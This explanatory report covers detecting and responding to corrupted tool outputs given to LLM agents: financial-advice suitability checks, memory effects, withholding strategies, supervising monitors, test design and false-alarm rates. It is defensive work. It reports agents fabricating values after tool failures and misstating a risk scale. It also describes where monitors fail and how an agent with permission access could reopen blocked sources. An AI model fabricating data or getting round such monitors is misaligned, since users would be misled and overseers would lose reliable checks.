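| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.632 | 1.029 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 1.095 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.681 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.988 | 0.505 | 0.298 | 0.515 |

The preprint summarises these results as ratios of about 1 for NDCG and 0.51–0.74 for sNDCG. These don't match the mean scores beside them, probably because each ratio is an average of per-step ratios. Such averages can mislead. If one step's score doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and another's halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the mean score is unchanged but the average ratio is 1.25.

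Dividing the mean scores gives 0.97–1.09 for NDCG, which confirms that it stayed flat. For sNDCG, the result is 0.57–0.79 for six models and 0.98 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose mean score barely changed. The penalised score therefore showed a substantial loss in six of the seven models.

Wu and colleagues also tried a milder adjustment, in which grades blended the utility ranking with a safety ranking and the weights depended on the user's risk tolerance. This did not work, as the preservation ratios were still 0.96–1.24. A risky stock keeps part of its grade in such a blend, so a good utility ranking can compensate for poor suitability.

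Both forms of NDCG require a quality grade for every product. Few operators have these grades for live decisions, so both forms are more useful for testing an agent before deployment.

### The suitability check and its clean baseline

A live monitor can use a simpler rule. Wu and colleagues cap the acceptable risk score at 2 for users with low risk tolerance, 3 for moderate and 5 for high. A step counts as a violation if any recommended product's true risk score is above the user's limit.

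The preprint's headline figure of 65–93% is much less striking next to the clean rates of 46–78%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from 78.3% to 92.6% amounts to 33 additional steps out of 230. The adviser was already unsafe without the corruption, breaking the rule most of the time.

The effect is much larger in the stock lists for the first step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an unsuitable stock to only one of the ten users on clean data (Amazon, to the tenth user), but to all ten on corrupted data. For the other 22 steps, the overall rates imply violation rates of about 81% on clean data and 92% on corrupted data.

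The clean agent probably got worse after the first step because the recorded users chose riskier stocks than their stated tolerance allowed. For example, the second user started with low risk tolerance but said at step 12 that they had decided to buy Tesla. The agent then included Tesla in its clean list, which the rule counted as a violation.

Wu and colleagues therefore also inferred each user's tolerance from the first five stocks the user chose. By this measure, six of the ten users accepted more risk than they had stated, and the violation rate on corrupted data was only 34–65%. Three users had an inferred limit of 5, which no stock can exceed, so the highest possible rate was 70%. Wu and colleagues state that corruption raises the violation rate more with inferred tolerance than with stated tolerance, but the table they cite gives only the rates on corrupted data.

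The high clean baseline makes a violation poor evidence of corruption. Suppose that 1% of steps are corrupted and that Claude Sonnet 4.6's two rates apply. The probability that a step with a violation is corrupted is

(0.01 × 0.926) ÷ (0.01 × 0.926 + 0.99 × 0.783) ≈ 1.2%

so the alarm raises the probability only from 1% to 1.2%. The check can still stop an unsuitable recommendation, whatever caused it. It can also serve as a detector of corruption if the agent rarely breaks the rule on clean data, as at the first step of these conversations.

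### Why the violation rate saturates

One unsuitable product is enough for a violation, so longer lists produce more of them. If each product independently has a probability q of being above the limit, a list of n products contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For n = 4, raising q from 30% to 50% raises the violation rate only from 76% to 94%. When the rate is already high, the agent's recommendations can become much worse with little change in the rate.

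List length also distorts comparisons between models. The preprint notes that violations increase from Qwen2.5-7B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and suggests that models that follow instructions better also follow false data more faithfully, although it acknowledges that the models differ in size and training too. But the models also recommended different numbers of products. The third column below uses the formula with q = 50% for every model:

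| Model | Mean number of products, corrupted | Violations expected at q = 50% | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.52 | 65% | 65% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 1.91 | 73% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.26 | 79% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.57 | 83% | 80% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.06 | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.23 | 89% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.44 | 91% | 93% |

The calculation is rough, because products in the same list are not independent and the lists varied in length. Even so, list length alone could explain most of the difference between the models.

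The severity-weighted measure, called mean excess risk earlier, accounts for how far the riskiest product exceeds the limit. For a cautious user, Amazon counts as 2 points and Tesla as 3. Unlike the violation rate, this measure ranks the full attack above the one-point shifts. Corruption raised mean excess risk by 0.13 to 0.48 points across the seven models.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average excess across all steps rose from 1.383 on clean data to 1.652 on corrupted data, mainly because there were more violations. Dividing by the violation rate gives the average excess in steps with a violation, which barely changed, from 1.77 points to 1.78. The measure counts only the riskiest product in each list. For a cautious user, a list of Tesla and three suitable stocks has an excess of 3, and so does a list of Tesla, Amazon, Simon Property and 3M. Averaging the excess over all four products gives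 0.75 for the first list and 2.25 for the second, so an operator should record this average, or the share of unsuitable products, alongside the violation rate.

### The retail pilot

Wu and colleagues also ran a small retail pilot using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a catalogue of 20 products in five price tiers. Five invented customers each had 15 steps of dialogue, and the corruption inverted the price tiers. NDCG stayed at 96.7% of its value without corruption, although every corrupted step contained a violation.

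The preprint reports no violation rate for the clean retail sessions, which may also have been close to 100%, so the 100% rate under corruption doesn't establish how much harm the corruption caused. Decision divergence was 0.219, but there is no repeat divergence to compare it with. If repeat divergence was similar to the 0.174 in the financial task, most of the measured divergence was random variation. Wu and colleagues call the pilot too small for general claims. It justifies a larger retail study, but it isn't evidence that the financial results apply to retail.

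### Direct effects and effects through memory

A corrupted tool output can affect a decision directly, because the agent reads it in the same step. It can also act through memory, if an earlier output changed what the agent recorded about the user. Wu and colleagues separated the two pathways with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by combining the tool outputs of one run with the memory from the other:

| Tool outputs | Memory | Steps with a violation | Increase from clean | Divergence above repeat divergence |
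|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 78.3% | – | – |
| clean | corrupted | 83.0% | 4.7 points | 0.012 |
| corrupted | clean | 94.8% | 16.5 points | 0.140 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 92.6% | 14.3 points | 0.210 |

Corrupted tool outputs alone produced as many violations as the full attack. The 2.2-point difference between the last two rows is only five steps, so it does not show that clean memory increased violations. *Sell Me This Stock* states in its abstract that corrupting only the current step still produces 95% of the violations. In the earlier preprint, 94.8% is the share of all steps with a violation, so the abstract may have misdescribed the figure.

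Corrupted memory seems to affect divergence more than violations. The separate effects of corrupted memory and corrupted tool outputs add up to 0.152, less than the 0.210 for both together, so corrupted memory may strengthen the effect of corrupted tool outputs. The preprint concludes that the two effects overlap, but it again does not subtract repeat divergence.

The second user's conversation shows how memory can amplify an error. At step 3, the corrupted agent saw Simon Property and Amazon among its own recent recommendations and concluded that the user accepted moderate risk. It then raised the user's recorded risk tolerance from low to moderate. After the user chose Tesla at step 12, it raised the tolerance to high, while the clean agent raised it only from low to moderate. The difference lasted until the end of the conversation.

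An auditor who reads only the agent's memory misses the direct pathway. Even in the full attack, the memory matched the clean run's in 43.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's steps, yet the recommendations differed in 92% of those steps. Where the memory differed, an auditor without a clean run for comparison would see only a plausible entry such as "moderate".

The preprint goes further and states that most violations occurred while memory was identical, but its figures do not support this. Memory was identical in 101 steps (43.9%), so at most 47% of the 213 violations can have occurred with identical memory. The preprint bases its claim on a memory drift rate of 17%, but that figure measures the average difference across the memory's fields, not the share of steps in which memory differed.

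Memory may matter more in agents that keep fuller notes about their users, like those that Dabas and colleagues tested.

### Risk data and limits the agent cannot change

A suitability check works only if it uses the true risk scores. With the tool's false scores, it would have approved all three unsuitable stocks the first cautious user received. *Sell Me This Stock* concludes that safe deployment needs a suitability check based on a data source the agent cannot influence. A check on tool outputs needs the same kind of source, but for a suitability check the monitor has to look up only the few products in the final list.

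The user's limit also needs protection. If the check read the limit from the agent's memory, the second user's limit would rise from 2 to 5 by step 12, and the check would approve every stock in the market. The limit should instead come from a record that only the user or a human adviser can change, such as a signed questionnaire. If users want to take more risk, they can confirm the new limit outside the conversation.

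Wu and colleagues gave products without a reference score, such as TQQQ, the maximum score of 5. TQQQ would therefore still pass for a user with high tolerance, whose limit is 5, unless unknown products also require human approval.

### Harms that break no rule

A decision can harm the user without exceeding any limit. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that language models consistently favour particular investments, such as Apple shares, and that the bias is strongest for stocks. If corrupted data steers a cautious user from one suitable fund to another with higher fees, the decision still passes the suitability check. Similarly, in the shopping task in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, popularity claims led agents to choose a worse product that no rule prohibited. An operator can count how often the agent recommends each product and investigate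 any unexplained increase, but this reveals only a pattern over many decisions.

The suitability rule also sets a maximum risk score but no minimum. Under the inverted risk scores, the market-data tool would list Procter & Gamble and Verizon first for a user with high risk tolerance, who could end up with the two safest stocks in the market without triggering an alarm. The replay study did not test this case because all ten users had low or moderate stated tolerance. Adding a minimum risk score would catch it.

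Some harms appear only over several decisions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Each action is acceptable on its own, but together they can leak the credentials. In finance, an agent could keep recommending small purchases of the same suitable stock until most of the user's savings are in one company. A rule that checks each recommendation separately would miss this, but a limit on the share of savings in any one company would catch it.

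A check on the recommended products also does not cover the explanation that comes with them. In 79% of the steps in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited Tesla's false score, it described the score as "risk_score = 1 (highest risk)", which reverses the scale. A user who learns the reversed scale may misjudge other stocks later, even if every recommended product is suitable.

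## Acting on an alarm and testing the monitor

An alarm protects people only if it changes what the agent does. In *Sell Me This Stock*, a check against the model's own knowledge flagged 99–100% of corrupted steps on a frontier model, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall.

The possible improvement was probably small. In the earlier preprint by Wu and colleagues, corruption raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's violation rate by only about 14 points. If the effect was similar in the later version, even a perfect response to every alarm could have lowered the rate by no more than that, and a partial improvement would be hard to see with ten users. Still, near-perfect detection had no measurable benefit.

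### Why a warning is not a safeguard

Adding a warning to the agent's context doesn't remove the false figures, and the model reads both before it decides. In the financial task, the agent needs risk scores to choose stocks. A warning that the scores may be false doesn't provide replacements, and the software doesn't prevent the agent from using the false scores.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested what a warning has to contain. Their monitor learns rules from clean tool outputs, such as that a price is always positive. If an output breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on unchanged with a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use. They ran four models on 80 multi-step tasks with faulty tools, and the notes raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%.

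The gain seems to have come from the list of tools. In a separate test, agents that received the warning without the list did no better than agents that received no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Naming the broken rule instead of giving a general caution made no detectable difference, although the test could have missed an effect of up to about 18 points.

A warning can therefore help if it offers the agent an alternative, but it doesn't guarantee a safe decision, since 230 of the 320 runs with notes failed. Panthi and Abdelfattah also excluded hostile tools, which could add their own text to explain away a discrepancy.

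### What agents do when data is missing

A stronger response is to withhold the corrupted output from the agent, but the agent may then make up the missing data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often this happens. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. A tool call in each run failed in one of nine ways, and every task could still be solved another way.

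The researchers compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the known correct results. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if it gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
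| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Agents fabricated most often, in 38.3% of runs, when a tool reported success but returned incomplete or rescaled data. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, so the rate with degraded data was probably higher. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

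Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, so most of the variance came from neither.

Agents rarely questioned incomplete or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs, they repeated the faulty call at most once, and in 27.8% of those 554 runs they fabricated values. Telling agents never to invent values lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate stayed at about 40% for incomplete data because the instruction has little effect on an agent that does not realise anything is missing.

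### How to withhold an output

A further experiment by Kaynar and colleagues is the most useful for designing a monitor. They kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

| Returned to the agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
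| Statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing bad data with a clear refusal more than halved fabrication. It also produced more correct answers, presumably because agents then looked for the other source. In a task with only one source, withholding the data could not increase correct answers in this way.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested tasks of that kind. Each asked for a fact that only one tool could supply, such as an account balance, and the tool never returned a usable value. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the output could not support or invented a reason for refusing, such as a privacy policy. The table shows the main results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 172 tasks in the first row and 86 in each of the others:

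| Tool output | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Error status, after a timeout or server error | 0.0% |
| Success status, value cut off | 3.5% |
| Success status, empty result | 8.1% |
| Success status, outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success status, unreadable value | 23.3% |
| Success status, value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

A monitor that withholds a suspicious number should therefore return an error status and a message that the value is unavailable. Blanking out the number and leaving the success status in place is the worst method in the table. An error status is not always enough, since agents still fabricated 16.0% of the time after an explicit refusal in the multi-step tasks, where they had other data from which to construct an answer.

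The agent also needs an accepted way to report failure. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before every answer, and dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the output, with no way to report failure, reduced them only to 6.54%. Software can read the status line and stop the task. However, every tool output in the benchmark was unusable, so the test does not show how often the instruction would lead an agent to reject good data. It also provides little evidence about plausible wrong values, which an agent would probably mark as OK.

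### Choosing a response

Withholding is one of six responses, and an operator can combine them:

| Response | Fits when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | the agent can do without it or find the fact elsewhere | the agent invents the value |
| Use the last verified value | the true value changes slowly | the value is out of date |
| Switch source | an independent source exists | both sources share the fault |
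| Limit what the agent may do | the next action is hard to undo | the advice itself is harmful |
| Abstain | a wrong answer costs more than no answer | users lose good answers |
| Refer to a person | the decision is important and can wait | too many alarms to review |

Experiments on agents have mostly tested withholding and switching, so the case for the other four rests largely on reasoning about the task.

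How long the last verified value remains usable depends on how fast the true value moves. If a share price typically moves 2% a day and the daily moves are independent, the typical change after t days is

2% × √t

The old price is therefore usable for about (3 ÷ 2)² = 2.25 days when a decision can tolerate a 3% error. The software should show the user the value's date directly instead of relying on the agent to mention it.

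After an alarm, the operator should go back to the last value that an independent source confirmed, because earlier values that raised no alarm may also be wrong. In the earlier CUSUM example, the alarm came on day 15, but the figure for day 14 was already wrong by 1.4 standard deviations.

Switching to a source with a different origin is usually better than reusing an old value. After a note from Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor, agents switched to a listed substitute in 48.6% of cases and retried the same tool in 14.0%. If one substitute is clearly right, the software can switch to it automatically.

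Limiting the agent's actions lets useful work continue. For example, an agent with a suspicious invoice could prepare the payment but not send it. The limit must be in software that the agent cannot change. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4 solved 81.9% of the tasks with a blocked file, up from 9.7%. Unblocking the file was a legitimate repair in that test, but an agent with the same access could also reopen a source that a monitor had blocked.

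An agent should abstain when its answer depends on a value and no trustworthy one is available. It can still give the parts of the answer that do not use the suspicious output. Referring the case to a person makes sense for large or unusual decisions. The reviewer needs the original output, the value the monitor expected and its source, and the action the agent was about to take. The reviewer should read the agent's explanation last, because it may be persuasive even when it repeats false data.

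If the agent has already read the corrupted output, blocking later copies doesn't remove it from the context, but the software can restart the task from a point before that output. In a supporting experiment by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, a full restart after an agent had explicitly detected the corruption gave the right answer in all 81 graded attempts. The corruption affected only one call, though. If a tool is persistently faulty, the restarted task also needs a new source.

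Earlier decisions may also need correction. For gradual drift, a reasonable starting point for the review is the last day the cumulative sum was zero. In the CUSUM example this was day 5, but the drift began on day 1, so the review should go back somewhat further.

### What a supervising monitor changed

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that could send an agent back to correct its work. It used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reviewed every step after the first visible error and could intervene up to five times per run. Before the agent submitted its final answer, the monitor also applied up to four checks:

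1. A program searched the tool outputs for the main values in the answer and objected if it found none of them.
2. If the answer contained no value to check, the monitor asked the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, a program recalculated the result from the rows the agent had retrieved.
4. In the remaining cases, the model judged whether the answer addressed the original question.

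After an objection, the agent could revise its answer once.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without check 4 | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

Correct answers rose by about 20 points for both Llama agents. For Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by 5.7 points, but fabrications fell by 6.9 points. The full monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, and the agents averaged 11 steps.

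For incomplete data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It did not act in 224 of the 324 runs, because it was triggered by error messages and those runs produced none. The recalculation did not help either, because a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. The monitor was therefore weakest against silent corruption, which needs a check before the agent uses the output.

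An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 flags, 46 were on wrong answers and 39 on correct ones, so the programmed checks were clearly better.

### A test procedure

An operator can test a monitor by replaying recorded tasks with known correct answers, as Wu and colleagues did with financial conversations. The tools should still run during the replay, because an agent may respond to an alarm by making a call that the recording does not contain. They should run in an isolated copy of the real system so that the test sends no real payments.

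1. Run each task several times on clean data without the monitor, to measure repeat divergence.
2. Run it with altered tool outputs, still without the monitor.
3. Repeat both kinds of run with the monitor and its responses switched on.
4. For each run, record what was altered, whether the agent received it, what correct evidence was available afterwards, and which answer the agent adopted. *When Tools Silently Lie* recommends tracking these because a second tool call alone does not show that the agent recovered.

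The alterations should cover different weaknesses:

| Corruption | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | a risk score changed by 1, 2 or 4 points | the smallest error the monitor detects |
| Wrong entity | shop 41's sales under the label "shop 14" | plausible values that agree with one another |
| Slanted text | a report reworded or shortened, with every figure still correct | checks on wording, selection and omission |
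| Constant bias | every price 1% too high from the first call | whether the baseline was correct |
| Slow ramp | a price error that grows by 0.1% a day | how much damage occurs before the alarm |

A test that uses slanted text also needs a neutral rewording of that text, because any change in wording could affect the agent. Where it makes sense, the test should include both brief and persistent cases of each kind of corruption.

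The operator should withhold at least one kind of corruption from whoever tunes the monitor and keep it for testing. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor detected 79.6% of silent faults from the benchmark they developed it for, but only about 46% of faults written by someone who had not seen its rules. It found 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor had no comparable test, and its instructions listed the classes of fault used in the experiment, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

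### Four separate results

A single score can hide a monitor that detects corruption without preventing harm, so the test should report four results.

The detection rate is the share of altered outputs reaching the agent that raised an alarm. In Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's experiment, 27 of 248 planned corruptions never took effect because the agent did not call the affected tool, so counting them as misses would understate the detection rate.

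Delay is the number of outputs, and the number of decisions, between the first altered output and the alarm. A delay of ten outputs may be harmless for an agent that writes a weekly report but not for one that trades after every output.

Operators measure the false alarm rate on clean runs. By the earlier formula for clean records, an operator needs 299 independent outputs without an alarm to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 0.01%. The test should also count how many good answers the monitor blocks, since a monitor like Gurram's can withhold most of them.

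Final harm is the share of decisions that break a requirement when judged by the true data. Let H_c be this share on clean data without the monitor, H_a the share on altered data without it, and H_m the share on altered data with it. The monitor then prevents

(H_a − H_m) ÷ (H_a − H_c)

of the additional harm. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates from the preprint, H_c is 78.3% and H_a is 92.6%. A monitor that detects every corruption but leaves the rate at 92.6% prevents none of the harm. One that lowers it to 82.0% prevents 10.6 ÷ 14.3, or about 74%.

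Task completion is a weak substitute for this measure. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's test with unfamiliar faults, a corrupted value spread further in about one in five of the runs where they could trace it, and about two thirds of the runs where it spread still counted as successful.

The scoring also needs checking. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two models to sort runs into types of behaviour, the models agreed on only 67% of them. They agreed on 94% when comparing final answers with the correct results.

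### Why most alarms are false

Corruption is much rarer in normal use than in a test. Suppose agents receive one million tool outputs a day, of which 100 are corrupted, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It raises 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A false alarm rate of 1% is realistic. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor flagged 1.39% of clean outputs in its development tests and 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. Some of the flagged responses from public tools were real faults.

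False alarms can also do harm. In 114 pairs of clean runs, the notes turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures. At the pessimistic end of the estimates, the notes would do more good than harm only if at least about a third of tasks contained a fault.

A second check on the flagged outputs can remove most false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. This leaves 85.5 true alarms and about 100 false ones a day, and it has to examine only 10,094 outputs instead of a million. The result depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both use the same outdated reference, the second might confirm half of the false alarms:

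| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Share real | Corruptions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 |
| Independent second check | 85.5 | 100 | 46% | 14.5 |
| Second check with shared errors | 85.5 | 5,000 | 1.7% | 14.5 |
| Stricter threshold for all outputs | 70 | 100 | 41% | 30 |
| Threshold based on risk | 70 | 199 | 26% | 30 |

The last two rows assume that a stricter threshold reduces false alarms to 0.01% and detection to 70%. With a risk-based threshold, the operator keeps the sensitive setting for the 1% of outputs that affect large decisions and uses the strict one for the rest. If corruption is spread evenly, one corrupted output a day affects a large decision.

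The thresholds in the two rows miss almost the same number of corruptions, but the ones missed by the risk-based threshold do less harm. Suppose a missed corruption costs $10,000 in a large decision and $10 in any other. The expected daily loss is then about $3,300 with the strict threshold for everything and about $800 with the risk-based one. The risk-based threshold raises 99 more alarms a day, which would cost about $500 if each review costs $5, so it is worthwhile.

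The same reasoning determines when to involve a person. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that a review would prevent and c the cost of the review, a review is worthwhile when

p × L > c

After one check, p is 0.94%, so a $5 review is worth its cost only if more than about $530 is at stake. After an independent second check, p is 46%, and the threshold falls to about $11.

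Grouping alarms by tool also makes them more informative, because a broken feed usually affects many outputs at once. Suppose the million outputs come from 1,000 tools with 1,000 outputs each. A healthy tool causes about 10 false alarms a day, and rarely more than 20. If all 100 corrupted outputs come from one tool, that tool causes about 104 alarms. A single alarm from it would be weak evidence, but the daily count identifies the faulty tool almost with certainty, and the operator can switch to another source for all of its outputs.
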